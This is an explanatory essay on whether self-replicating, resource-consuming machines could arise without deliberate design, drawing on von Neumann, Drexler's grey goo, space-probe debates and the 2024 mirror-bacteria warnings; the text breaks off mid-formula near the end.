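# Could self-replicating, resource-consuming machines arise without anyone designing them?

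## What counts as a self-replicating machine that nobody designed

A self-replicating machine is a machine that builds working copies of itself. Living things do this, and people have argued since the late seventeenth century about whether human-made objects could too. Software can do it, and Nils Aall Barricelli ran self-copying patterns of numbers on a computer in Princeton in 1953. But in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history of the subject, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin (2020) described a physical machine that gathers all its own raw materials and manufactures its own duplicate as "a distant dream".

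Engineers working towards self-replicating machines mostly want them because a factory that could build another factory would be very valuable. The worry here is about a machine, program or network of machines that copies itself, uses up resources and gives people nothing useful in return. The usual reply is that nobody would build such a thing and that it is far too complicated to arise by accident. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence and on how we define self-replication and design.

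### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication in the late 1940s, starting from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In lectures in December 1949, von Neumann said that a machine that builds another must generally contain a complete description of it, plus rules for building it. Each generation should therefore be simpler than its parent. Yet organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and their descendants have grown more complex over evolutionary time.

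His way out was to imagine a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, and to divide it up as follows:

- a constructor, A, which reads the description of any machine X and builds X from loose parts;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on at the right moments;
- the description itself, a chain of coded instructions, written φ(X).

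Now give the combination A + B + C a description of A + B + C. The controller starts the copier, which turns one description into two. It then starts the constructor, which builds a new A + B + C and uses up one of the descriptions in doing so. Finally the controller ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. Tim Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, writes the result as a single line, in which the arrow stands for construction:

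A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that with only two descriptions, the parent ends up with none and cannot reproduce again. The copier has to make a third description if both machines are to keep reproducing.

The scheme uses the same chain in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a string to copy without interpreting it. The machine's description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Luis Rocha (2025), in *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically-inspired computing*, points out that cells also use genes in both ways, translating them into protein and copying them for their offspring. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, compare the scheme to an enormous Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also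 made of Lego.

Von Neumann's scheme also allows a further machine, D, to be added to the description, and the system then produces D each time it reproduces. D can be any machine, and it is the part that does the useful work. If a random error alters the part of the description covering A, B or C, the next generation will usually be unable to reproduce. If the error falls in the part covering D, the offspring copies itself as well as its parent did but produces an altered machine, D′. Von Neumann called this "the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation". Nothing in the scheme checks whether D′ is useful, so a machine that no longer does its intended work but still reproduces is one of the standard outcomes of the design. The larger D's share of the description, the more of the errors will fall there.

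Von Neumann postponed the question of fuel and energy and made no provision for repair. He also argued that there must be a minimum complexity below which machines can only make things simpler than themselves. He guessed that this minimum was "in the millions" of parts for machines built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

### Kinds of replicator, and degrees of closure

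A *self-replicator* is a system that makes working copies of itself, including the instructions for making further copies. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their book, Taylor and Dorin also require the machine (or manufacturing plant) to collect and process its raw materials within some defined range of environments. They sort work on the subject by its goal. A *standard-replicator* only makes faithful copies. An *evo-replicator* makes copies that vary in heritable ways, so that a population of them can evolve. A *maker-replicator* manufactures other goods as well as copies of itself. These categories can overlap, since von Neumann's machine with its D is both a maker and capable of evolving. But builders of evo-replicators tend to hope for surprises, while builders of maker-replicators tend to see them as the main hazard and try to prevent evolution.

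An *unproductive replicator* is a self-replicator that consumes resources and produces nothing people want beyond more copies of itself. It could be a standard-replicator from the start or a maker-replicator whose D has gone wrong.

Plenty of equipment comes close to self-replication but falls short. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, two writers on molecular manufacturing, use the term *autoproductive system* for a set of tools with which someone can make a duplicate set, but only with substantial outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a proposed example. A tiny robotic arm assembles a second arm on a facing surface, the two arms assemble two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The parts come from a separate lithographic process, and the arms carry no instructions to pass on. Power and control signals also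 come from outside, so an operator can stop the process with a switch.

Engineers use the term *closure* to describe how little outside help a machine needs to replicate. A machine has *production closure* if it can make all its own components, and *material closure* if it can gather all the raw materials for its offspring from its surroundings. Taylor and Dorin mention energy closure as a possible further requirement, or else as a part of material closure. All of these are matters of degree. A semiconductor plant makes intricate chips, some of which are used to control the machines in such plants, but its production closure is very low because it cannot make the rest of its equipment. A *free-living replicator* (Phoenix and Drexler say "free-range") is at the far end of the scale, finding its own materials and energy in an environment that nobody has prepared for it. A bacterium in a pond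 does this, but no machine does.

### Doubling, and what stops it

Suppose that a replicator needs a time T to make one copy, and that each copy sets to work at once. Starting from N₀ machines, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Drexler's example, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, is a molecular-scale device of a billion atoms. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Ten hours is enough time for 36 rounds of copying. If every copy also builds copies, that produces 2^36, or about 69 billion, devices, compared with 36 copies if only the original builds them.

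These devices float in a bottle of chemicals and can multiply only until the chemicals run out. A gram of carbon contains roughly 5 × 10^22 atoms, enough for 5 × 10^13 devices of a billion atoms each if carbon is all they need. Starting from a single device, the population reaches that number after between 45 and 46 doublings, in less than thirteen hours, and then stops growing because no carbon is left. The devices use half of the carbon in the last 17 minutes. A thousand times as much carbon would allow only ten more doublings, which would take less than three hours.

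In practice growth usually slackens before the ceiling, as the machines compete for what is left. The simplest equation for that is the logistic one,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the number of machines that the environment can support and r, the initial growth rate, equals 0.693/T. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is close to exponential; as N approaches K the bracket shrinks to zero.

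Both formulas assume that the machines don't break. A population grows only if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy before it fails, so a replicator that is too slow or fragile dies out even when materials are abundant. Taylor and Dorin credit the mathematician Edward Moore with observing that a machine that reproduces fast enough can tolerate a fair amount of failure, and so has less need to maintain itself.

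### Some awkward cases

**Fire** spreads, consumes resources and can ruin everyone in its path without any help, but it doesn't copy instructions. A grass fire started by a candle burns like any other grass fire, because its character depends on the fuel and the air, not on the flame that lit it. Fire is therefore not a self-replicator, though it shows that runaway growth can do harm without one.

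Von Neumann himself raised **crystals** as a problem case. A fragment of crystal in a suitable solution will seed more crystal with the same pattern, and he noted that this meets any naive definition of self-reproduction, although nobody wants to count it. He therefore added the requirement that a self-reproducing system be able to pass on mutations. Taylor complains, with some justification, that later researchers misunderstood this and dismissed crystals as trivial because they copy through the laws of physics alone. Von Neumann's objection was that a crystal has so few variants to pass on. On either reading, a crystal has no separate instructions and needs the right kind of solution, which can occur naturally or be prepared by a chemist. Whether the chemist benefits from the crystals has no bearing on whether they replicate.

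A **virus** is harder to classify. It carries instructions that its copies inherit, and these vary and evolve, but it lacks most of the machinery. In von Neumann's terms, a virus is largely φ with some packaging, and the host cell provides the constructor. Taylor finds a similar arrangement in Tierra, a computer environment for self-copying programs, where the operating system supplies the constructor and the controller, and each program need only specify how to copy itself. A virus seems to count as a self-replicator because it supplies the instructions for its own copies, but it is certainly not free-living. An ordinary infection also benefits no one, including the virus, which has no use for copies of itself.

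The virus also shows that "prepared environment" can mean two things. Someone may have stocked the environment for the replicators, as with Drexler's bottle, or it may contain what they need for some other reason, as a cell contains copying machinery that it uses itself. Taylor and Dorin point out that a replicator can be simpler when its surroundings do more of the work. Von Neumann's figure of millions of parts therefore applies to a machine among very simple parts, not to all replicators. The threshold could be far lower in surroundings already full of machinery.

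A blacksmith can use their tools to make another hammer, another pair of tongs and, with patience, another anvil. The smith supplies the instructions from memory, fetches the iron and does the hammering. This is an autoproductive system. It benefits the smith and the customers, and continues only as long as they want more tools.

The **car industry** is a larger version of the blacksmith's shop, and a harder case. Robots in factories build the cars, other factories build the robots, and trucks made by the industry carry parts between them. Taylor and Dorin allow for this arrangement, in which a group of different machines together build a copy of every machine in the group. The car industry does copy its instructions, in drawings, software and staff training. At present it needs people at many points, and it depends on mines, power stations and roads that other people run. So it too is autoproductive,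 though automation reduces the amount of outside help it needs.

The car industry benefits drivers, workers and shareholders, including some who would profit from its growth even if the cars were poor, which raises the question of whose benefit counts. The definition of an unproductive replicator is framed only in terms of what "people" want, which most naturally means anyone at all. A computer worm that steals money is therefore productive for the thief, however bad it is for everyone else. If the thief goes to prison and the worm keeps sending money to a closed account, it becomes unproductive even though its code hasn't changed.

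### From Butler's clover to grey goo

Early enthusiasts saw no danger in self-multiplying machines, which they expected to provide abundance for free. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, traces this expectation to John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who in 1833 based the finances of his utopia on a tenfold increase in machines every year.

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*, and in 1863 he published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper suggesting that people were creating their own successors. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he considers the objection that machines reproduce only because people make them do so. He replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and that people may play the bee's role for machines. He adds that a machine need not directly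 produce its own likeness to count as reproducing, since a butterfly lays an egg rather than a butterfly. Commerce drives the process in his account. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler feared that people would keep improving the machinery that makes machinery because each step was profitable. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac", a nationwide network of automatic factories runs without people. It produces food, consumer goods and small replicas of more factories, and when it is close to destruction it shoots out metal seeds that grow into new ones. *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication*, from History of Information, dates the story to the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a recent proposal for a metal shed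 about a metre on each side, packed with robot arms and machine tools, borrows the name "Autofac" for the device.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described a self-replicating factory the size of a bacterium. He gave the name *grey goo* to tiny free-living replicators that turn living matter into copies of themselves. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by Freitas, quotes a passage from the book in which artificial "bacteria" spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler later decided such an accident was unlikely, but most people who have heard of runaway replicators have heard of this version.

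### Three routes, and the argument against them

Butler, Dick and Drexler were describing different things, and "without deliberate design" is loose enough to cover several histories.

In *spontaneous emergence*, a self-replicator appears without anyone having built it. This is the only route that involves no design at all. Examples would be an ordinary machine that happened to break in a way that made it start copying itself, or a self-copying program that formed out of random code.

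*Loss of function* starts with a machine that people designed to copy itself and do a job. A change that nobody designed then makes it stop doing the job, but it keeps copying itself, as when D becomes D′.

*Aggregate replication* is the route Butler described. People design and build many machines separately, each for a good reason, and the machines come to reproduce themselves as a group, which nobody designed them to do.

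The case for not worrying about any of this is seldom set out in full. Put as strongly as it deserves, it goes:

1. Nobody gains from an unproductive replicator, so nobody has a reason to build one.
2. Building a replicator of any sort is hard and costly, so nobody will do it idly or by mistake.
3. Complexity of the kind a replicator needs does not arise by chance.
4. A replicator that someone builds to be useful stays useful.

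Therefore no unproductive replicator will exist unless someone makes one on purpose, out of malice, say, or to prove that it is possible.

This argument is respectable, and von Neumann would have accepted much of it. He thought organisms so improbable that their existence would be a miracle if they did not reproduce. But he also saw that if even one arose by some odd accident in a tolerable environment, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply". Because one success is enough, the claim about chance has to cover every trial in every suitable place, including surroundings like the virus's, where most of the machinery is already present. The argument also claims that useful replicators stay useful. Von Neumann's D′ shows that they need not, but it doesn't show how often they would stop being useful or whether those that did would prosper.

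Aggregate replication poses another problem for the argument, because it could happen even if all four claims were true. Each machine in the group is worth its cost, so people have a reason to build it. The total cost is spread across thousands of separate buyers, none of whom is paying for a replicator. No improbable event is needed, and the group has no original purpose to keep, since nobody built it to be a useful replicator. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, that a self-replicator always starts as a single thing that somebody either builds or finds by accident.

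## Why designers would have no reason to build one

The most careful defence of the first premise, that nobody gains from an unproductive replicator, is "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler published in *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. It is about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making things by placing reactive molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, but most of the paper's reasoning applies to any factory that can make more factories.

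### The factory and the forager

Self-replicating machines are attractive because they can double in number, but a fixed factory can double too if it makes the parts for the next one. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposes production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), according to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A manufacturer can therefore grow exponentially without a free-living replicator. Phoenix and Drexler ask whether it would ever be worthwhile to add the abilities that let a machine sustain itself.

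A free-living replicator that fed on soil, leaves or seawater would need equipment to break down a mixture of many compounds, pick out the useful parts and get rid of the rest. A factory doesn't need this equipment if it can buy a pure chemical. One nanofactory design, for example, runs on canisters of acetylene that a chemical plant has already purified in bulk.

Von Neumann's machine has to carry its own description, whereas a factory owner can keep the plans on one computer and send each machine its instructions as it works. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture and list three advantages: the machines become smaller and simpler, the owner can quickly switch them to a new product, and they are "inherently safe". They point out that the nucleus of a living cell similarly sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the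 structures that assemble proteins. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had already suggested in 1967 that the control system could stay outside a self-reproducing workshop. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, Zuse admitted that one might then question whether the workshop was really self-replicating, but he suspected that this would be the most useful way to build it.

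Keeping the plans outside the machine also avoids the problem of von Neumann's D′. A machine with no description of itself has none to pass on, so damage to it doesn't become a heritable change. An error in the central plans would still affect every machine that received them, but the owner could correct it in one place.

The last ability is movement. A forager has to travel and survive the weather, but a factory machine can stay bolted down while conveyor belts bring it parts. Drexler and his colleagues adopted Ralph Merkle's convergent assembly scheme, in which small machines make tiny blocks and larger machines join them into bigger and bigger pieces. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the press release for the paper, compares one of these machines removed from the factory to a light bulb removed from its socket.

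Every ability that a free-living replicator needs would slow a manufacturer's production, and the effect compounds. If, for example, the extra equipment doubled each machine's mass and assembly speed stayed the same, each copy would take twice as long to build. In the time a factory's machines took to double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, the free-living machines would double only five times, growing 32-fold. A firm that chose the free-living machines would lose badly to one that didn't, even leaving safety aside.

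Phoenix and Drexler make a similar case about weapons. An attacker wants a weapon that reaches its target, does its damage and stops. A replicating weapon uses much of its time and material to copy itself, has to carry equipment for foraging, and may come back to the country that released it. Someone with a nanofactory could instead make a very large number of ordinary weapons. In their abstract, Phoenix and Drexler predict that weapon systems will be "both easier to build and more likely to draw investment" than runaway replicators, so they see arms control as the more urgent problem.

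I find the manufacturing half of this argument convincing and the military half less so. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon, and smallpox replicates. Its weapon-makers didn't have to design a replicator, because smallpox already existed.

### Drexler in 1986 and in 2004

Drexler had once worried about the machines that he and Phoenix dismissed. In *Engines of Creation* he reasoned that early replicators could beat living organisms by using better components, just as transistor computers beat those with vacuum tubes. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. He thought such replicators might be "superior" in the evolutionary sense but less inspiring than crabgrass. He called molecular building machines "assemblers", and concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

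He also thought then that states would want replicators as weapons. They could use programmable "germs" to wage a kind of germ warfare. In his view, a single speck made of ordinary elements could be enough to destroy all life, whereas nuclear bombs need rare isotopes and a lot of hardware. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that a balance of power between states would leave some problems unsolved, including hobbyists and accidents.

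By 2004, Drexler had changed his mind about what the machines would look like. His first paper on the subject, in 1981, used living cells as its model, so his early designs replicated as cells do. After working through the engineering, he took the factory as his model instead. In a newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. He wished he had started with the image of a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks, and he hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the field.

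Drexler still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he withdrew the assumption that industry would be full of small self-sufficient replicators, any of which might escape. The reassurance therefore depends on industry taking the factory route. Drexler's own history is also a slight problem for the first premise. He was a capable designer with no ill intent, and he spent several years proposing self-replicating assemblers because biology was the best model he had, so designers may take some time to discover that they have no good reason to build something.

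The wording also became stronger. The abstract of the June paper says that people could build dangerous replicators "with great difficulty and little incentive". Nine days after the paper appeared, Drexler claimed in his article that there was "no incentive for anyone" to build them. The difference between little and no incentive hardly matters for a manufacturer, but it is very important when the claim covers everybody who might ever try.

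### When foraging pays

Neither the factory nor the forager compared here exists. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible even in principle. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency of such systems. Still, the case for pure feedstock and fixed machinery doesn't depend much on those numbers, because ordinary factories already work this way.

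This argument depends much more on having suppliers. A factory doesn't need equipment to gather and process its own raw materials and fuel when a chemical plant, a power station and a road are nearby. Far from all of these, a manufacturer must either haul supplies or find them on the spot, and foraging makes sense if hauling costs more than the foraging equipment. Martine Rothblatt (2009) makes this case for space settlement. By her count, the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, contains more than 100,000 minor planets, and she argues that self-replicating nanobots could make them habitable much faster than separate deliveries to each one.

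Even on Earth, manufacturers and customers have different incentives. A firm that sells canisters of acetylene has good reason to make machines that need them, while a customer who is tired of paying for canisters has a reason to make acetylene at home from carbon dioxide and water. Doing so would move the equipment as a whole a long way towards material closure, even though the customer wants only cheaper goods and has no interest in replicators.

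J. Storrs Hall, in a post for the Foresight Institute, raises a different difficulty, which is that self-replication is a poor guide to how much a machine can do. He imagines two nanofactories:

- Machine 1 takes in acetylene, turns it into tiny standard blocks, and assembles the blocks into products.
- Machine 2 takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only does the assembling.

Machine 1 and Machine 2 can make the same range of products, and the user of either has to buy supplies. Machine 2 has perhaps a tenth of the functions of Machine 1, and its job is so simple that an engineer could probably design it entirely out of blocks, which would let it copy itself. Machine 1 could make a Machine 2 but not a copy of itself, because it would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to make its own block-making equipment. Hall argues that Machine 1, which doesn't replicate, would be more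 useful to a hostile government trying to acquire the whole technology. He concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a criterion for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

He is persuasive about abuse but goes too far about accidents, because a machine that can't copy itself can't multiply by accident, whatever else it may do. He also doesn't point out that if Machine 2 can copy itself just because it is simple and its supplies are elaborate, a firm could end up selling self-replicators without wanting any, because a convenient design happened to allow replication. Machine 2 isn't dangerous by itself, since it stops when the cassettes run out, but it undermines the idea that replication must always be an expensive feature that somebody has to choose to add.

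### Amusement, blackmail and defence

Freitas and Merkle accept nearly all of the engineering case. They agree that free-living replicators may be undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, but write that it doesn't follow "that nobody will build them". They point out that safe and dangerous versions of a technology usually exist side by side, such as household bleach and chemical weapons, or model aeroplanes and bombers.

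Freitas and Merkle's best evidence is computer viruses, because most early virus writers had no commercial reason to write them. They draw on the journalist Clive Thompson, who in early 2004 visited Mario, an Austrian programmer who had put a program online that generated malicious software for anyone who wanted it. Thompson typed in a name, answered yes when the program offered to overwrite every file, and received a finished three-kilobyte file. A notice warned him that spreading it was illegal.

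Thompson found that the work was split between two groups. Skilled virus writers published their code but mostly didn't release the viruses. Some kept their virus-writing computers off the internet or sent new viruses straight to antivirus companies. The people who released viruses were often "script kiddies", teenagers or students who couldn't have written the code and had little idea how it worked. Viruses could therefore spread without any one person having both the ability to build one and the wish to see it spread, a possibility that someone looking for a single person with enough skill and motive would overlook.

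The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, took such hobbyists seriously. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center judged that grey goo has essentially no military or commercial value and only limited value to terrorists, but could be used for blackmail, since cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive. It thought that grey goo could not arise by accident, because the machine would need to combine five separate capabilities, but that someone could build it deliberately. According to Open Philanthropy, Phoenix has argued that someone will probably try to make it eventually, although he and Drexler both expect other dangers from nanotechnology to come first.

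Fear of other people's replicators could also be a motive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suspected that the move away from self-replicating assemblers was largely political. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* recounts that he thought people would still need them as a defence against malevolent ones. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the defence is only worth having if somebody builds the attacker. But people who distrust each other can easily reason this way, and each would describe their own replicators as protective.

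A claim that nobody will do something also gets weaker as the number of people able to do it grows. If n people could each build a replicator, and each has an independent chance p of trying, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one person tries is about 1% among ten capable people, 63% among a thousand, and more than 99% among five thousand. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't, and someone who tried could easily fail. Even so, the premise is much more likely to hold while only a few laboratories can do the work than once the tools are cheap. This may be why Phoenix and Drexler recommended a ban on dangerous replicators in the same paper that argued hardly anyone would want one.

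The vandal and the blackmailer fall under the exception for people who build a replicator on purpose, so they don't refute the argument as a whole, but they do show that the exception is wide. Once working designs are in circulation, people who don't understand them can alter them and release the results, which are then only partly the product of deliberate design.

### The dispute over space probes

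Astronomers had argued about the same premise on a larger scale two decades earlier. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor, a machine that can build anything it has instructions for, and would use it to explore the galaxy. The economics are the reverse of the factory's, because nobody can ship feedstock between stars and the probe has to find its own. *More Recent Developments* quotes him as saying that "the entire resources of that solar system become available" to the species that controls the machine. The machine also can't become obsolete, because its owners can send it new designs by radio.

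Tipler built on an argument by Michael Hart to argue that there are no other intelligent species, since we see no probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that the argument needs only one civilisation to send probes, because by now they should have reached every star. Drexler used a similar argument in *Engines of Creation*. He expected "competition or sheer curiosity" to drive at least some civilisations outward and, seeing no sign of them, concluded that we may well be alone. That reasoning fits poorly with his later confidence that nobody would have an incentive to build a runaway replicator on Earth.

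In letters to *Physics Today* in March 1982, summarised by Science Frontiers, several readers doubted that an intelligent civilisation would be stupid enough to build such machines. Some said that exploring in person would be more fun. Others warned that the machines would consume huge amounts of energy and materials, might come to treat their makers as competitors, and could change their behaviour if radiation damaged their programs. One writer described humankind as a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine that liked to explore and had already invaded the Earth.

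Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983) that machines which multiply without limit would threaten everyone, including the civilisation that launched them. A prudent civilisation would therefore not build them, and would have good reason to destroy any that others built.

Tipler's argument requires one civilisation to build replicating probes, while Sagan and Newman's requires every capable civilisation to hold back, or the prudent ones to catch the exceptions. An empty sky can't settle the matter, because it would look the same whether every capable civilisation had been prudent or none had ever existed. Nobody in this dispute imagined a civilisation that wanted an unproductive replicator. Tipler's probe does valuable work for its owners, and his critics feared what it might do after it stopped doing that work.

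### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently faced a version of this choice with mirror bacteria, which nobody has made but which might be possible to build. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

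Researchers had respectable motives for working towards a mirror bacterium. The body's enzymes mostly can't break down mirror-image proteins, so drugs made from them could last longer in a patient. Chemists can make small mirror molecules directly, but large ones are slow and expensive to produce. A mirror bacterium could make them in a tank, as ordinary bacteria now make insulin, and the viruses that sometimes ruin such batches couldn't infect it. Some researchers also simply wanted to know whether a living mirror cell could be built.

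The factory argument fits biotechnology worst. A bacterium stores its own instructions and makes its own parts, and many species can forage. Phoenix and Drexler would count all of these abilities against a design, but in biotechnology they come with the organism and an engineer has to do extra work to remove them, so the self-replicator is the cheaper factory. Leonard Ornstein, in his reply to Tipler, noted that Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel had already proposed sending microorganisms instead of machines on an interstellar probe, an idea with much the same appeal.

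In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them, including Adamala, had themselves worked towards creating mirror cells. They worried mainly that immune systems, which recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, might not respond properly to mirror-image molecules. Mirror bacteria could then cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants. Viruses that prey on bacteria couldn't infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be poor at eating them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and a photosynthetic version would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

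The group thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders not support work toward it, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. They did not ask for an end to research on mirror-image molecules, because chemists can pursue most of the medical benefits without a living mirror cell. Like Phoenix and Drexler, they separated the useful product from the replicator that might make it.

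In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what the restraint should cover. They disagreed more about the steps towards a mirror bacterium than about the finished bacterium. A mirror ribosome, for example, would be very useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism was still a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back valuable research. The restraint was voluntary and depended on scientists and funders continuing to agree.

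This result gives the first premise mixed support. Researchers gave up work they had wanted to do, which shows that Sagan and Newman's prudence exists. But they gave it up after somebody looked hard at the dangers, and before that they had incentives to pursue it. None of them wanted an unproductive replicator. They wanted drugs and knowledge, which a mirror bacterium that escaped from the tank would not have provided.

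Phoenix and Drexler's argument is strong when a manufacturer with nearby suppliers is choosing what sort of machine to build. A free-living replicator would be a bad choice, and a manufacturer that built one would lose out to competitors. But incentives affect only what people choose, so they have no bearing on loss of function or spontaneous emergence, and they may even favour aggregate replication.

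## Whether an ordinary machine could become a free-living replicator by malfunction

Incentives can't prevent a malfunction, so protection has to come from the second and third premises, that replicators are hard to build and that their kind of complexity doesn't arise by chance. Both premises hold up well for physical machines. A broken car doesn't start making cars, and we can explain fairly precisely why.

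### What a broken machine would have to gain

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of the five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine:

- *mobility*, so that the machine can get from place to place;
- a *shell*, meaning a thin skin that protects it from ultraviolet light and stray chemicals;
- *control*, meaning full plans of the machine and enough computing power to follow them;
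- *metabolism*, which breaks down whatever chemicals the machine finds into simple feedstock;
- *fabrication*, which turns the feedstock into new machinery.

A nanofactory only needs to be able to fabricate things if its owner's computer holds the plans. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) compares a factory that runs on ready-purified chemicals to a drill press or a lathe, and points out that a device could not work as grey goo without the full set of functions.

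A fault acts on equipment that is already there, for example by jamming a valve open or leaving a motor running. A nanofactory with a broken off switch would keep making its product until the acetylene ran out, but it would not start digesting leaves. That would take a great deal of chemical machinery that the factory doesn't contain and that a fault is very unlikely to create.

Leaving out a capability is therefore much safer than switching it off. A single fault could turn a machine with all five capabilities and a software lock on copying into a free-living replicator. The Center wrote that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo "at any point". That claim is reasonable for the nanofactory it had in mind, but too strong if applied to every machine that people might later build with the same technology. For example, equipment for making acetylene at home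 would amount to a simple metabolism.

The list describes a microscopic device, but some larger machines already have some of the items on it. A delivery robot moves around, has a weatherproof body and carries a computer. It lacks the most complicated items, which are its own blueprints and the means to refine ore and make parts. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also concluded that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether it was possible.

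### Multiplying chances and adding waits

Suppose that a machine lacks four of the five capabilities, and that each year a fault has a one in a million chance of supplying any given one of them. That figure is invented, and absurdly generous. If the four events are independent and must all happen in the same year, the chance for one machine in one year is

(10^−6)^4 = 10^−24

With a million machines running, the average wait would be 10^18 years, or about 70 million times the age of the universe. If the changes could instead build up over a machine's twenty-year working life, the wait would fall to about 10^14 years, still thousands of times the age of the universe.

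Now suppose that each change is useful by itself, and that machines with the change multiply until all million machines have it. The first change appears after about a year. The second takes about another year, because a million machines can now acquire it instead of one. Even if the four changes have to come in a fixed order, they take only about four years, plus the time each needs to spread. The faults are as rare as before, but the waiting times add up, whereas in the first case the small probabilities multiplied.

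The second case needs something that keeps each useful change and copies it, which ordinary machines lack. If a fault made one lorry run better, the factory would still build the next one from the old drawings. An engineer might notice the improvement and alter the drawings, but then the change would be designed.

Engineers can, however, bring a machine closer to replication one useful feature at a time. Customers have good reasons to want machines that move, survive bad weather, carry their own plans or run on cheap raw materials, and each of these features leaves fewer capabilities for a fault to supply. Under the same invented odds, a million machines that each lacked only one capability would have about one accident a year. The number of missing capabilities therefore matters far more than the exact chance of a fault supplying any one of them.

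The calculation also assumes that changes occur independently, which is doubtful for programmable machines. One bad software update can change dozens of functions in every machine that receives it. This makes no difference to a lathe, which lacks the hardware to replicate, but it could matter a lot for a general-purpose robot that lacks only the instructions. A computer already contains nearly all the machinery a program needs to copy itself, and self-copying programs have appeared in simulations without anyone writing them.

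### How close real machines have come

The most substantial attempt to plan a physical self-replicator was a NASA study in 1980. Its leader, Richard Laing, had earlier shown in a simple computer model that a machine could reproduce by inspecting itself. His team's ideas included a factory that would grow on the Moon. NASA didn't pursue the project, and according to *More Recent Developments*, nobody had done a larger study of the subject by 2020.

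Later lunar proposals have focused on how to get started. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues suggested sending machines that could make only some of their own parts. People on Earth would operate them remotely at first, and the system would become more self-sufficient in stages. Alex Ellery has tried to design a replicator made entirely from lunar materials. He considers the motors a key hurdle, because the 3D printers his scheme relies on would have to print them. He sees no fundamental obstacle, though he admits many problems remain.

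3D printers on Earth had not achieved full self-replication either. Taylor and Dorin found that printers in 2020 still couldn't, in general, make a complete robot unaided, including its electronics, motors and power source. Other researchers had built robots that assemble copies of themselves from modules, but the robots didn't make the modules, which was the hard part.

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, puts rough numbers on the difference with a measure called the degree of self-replication:

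degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its input parts

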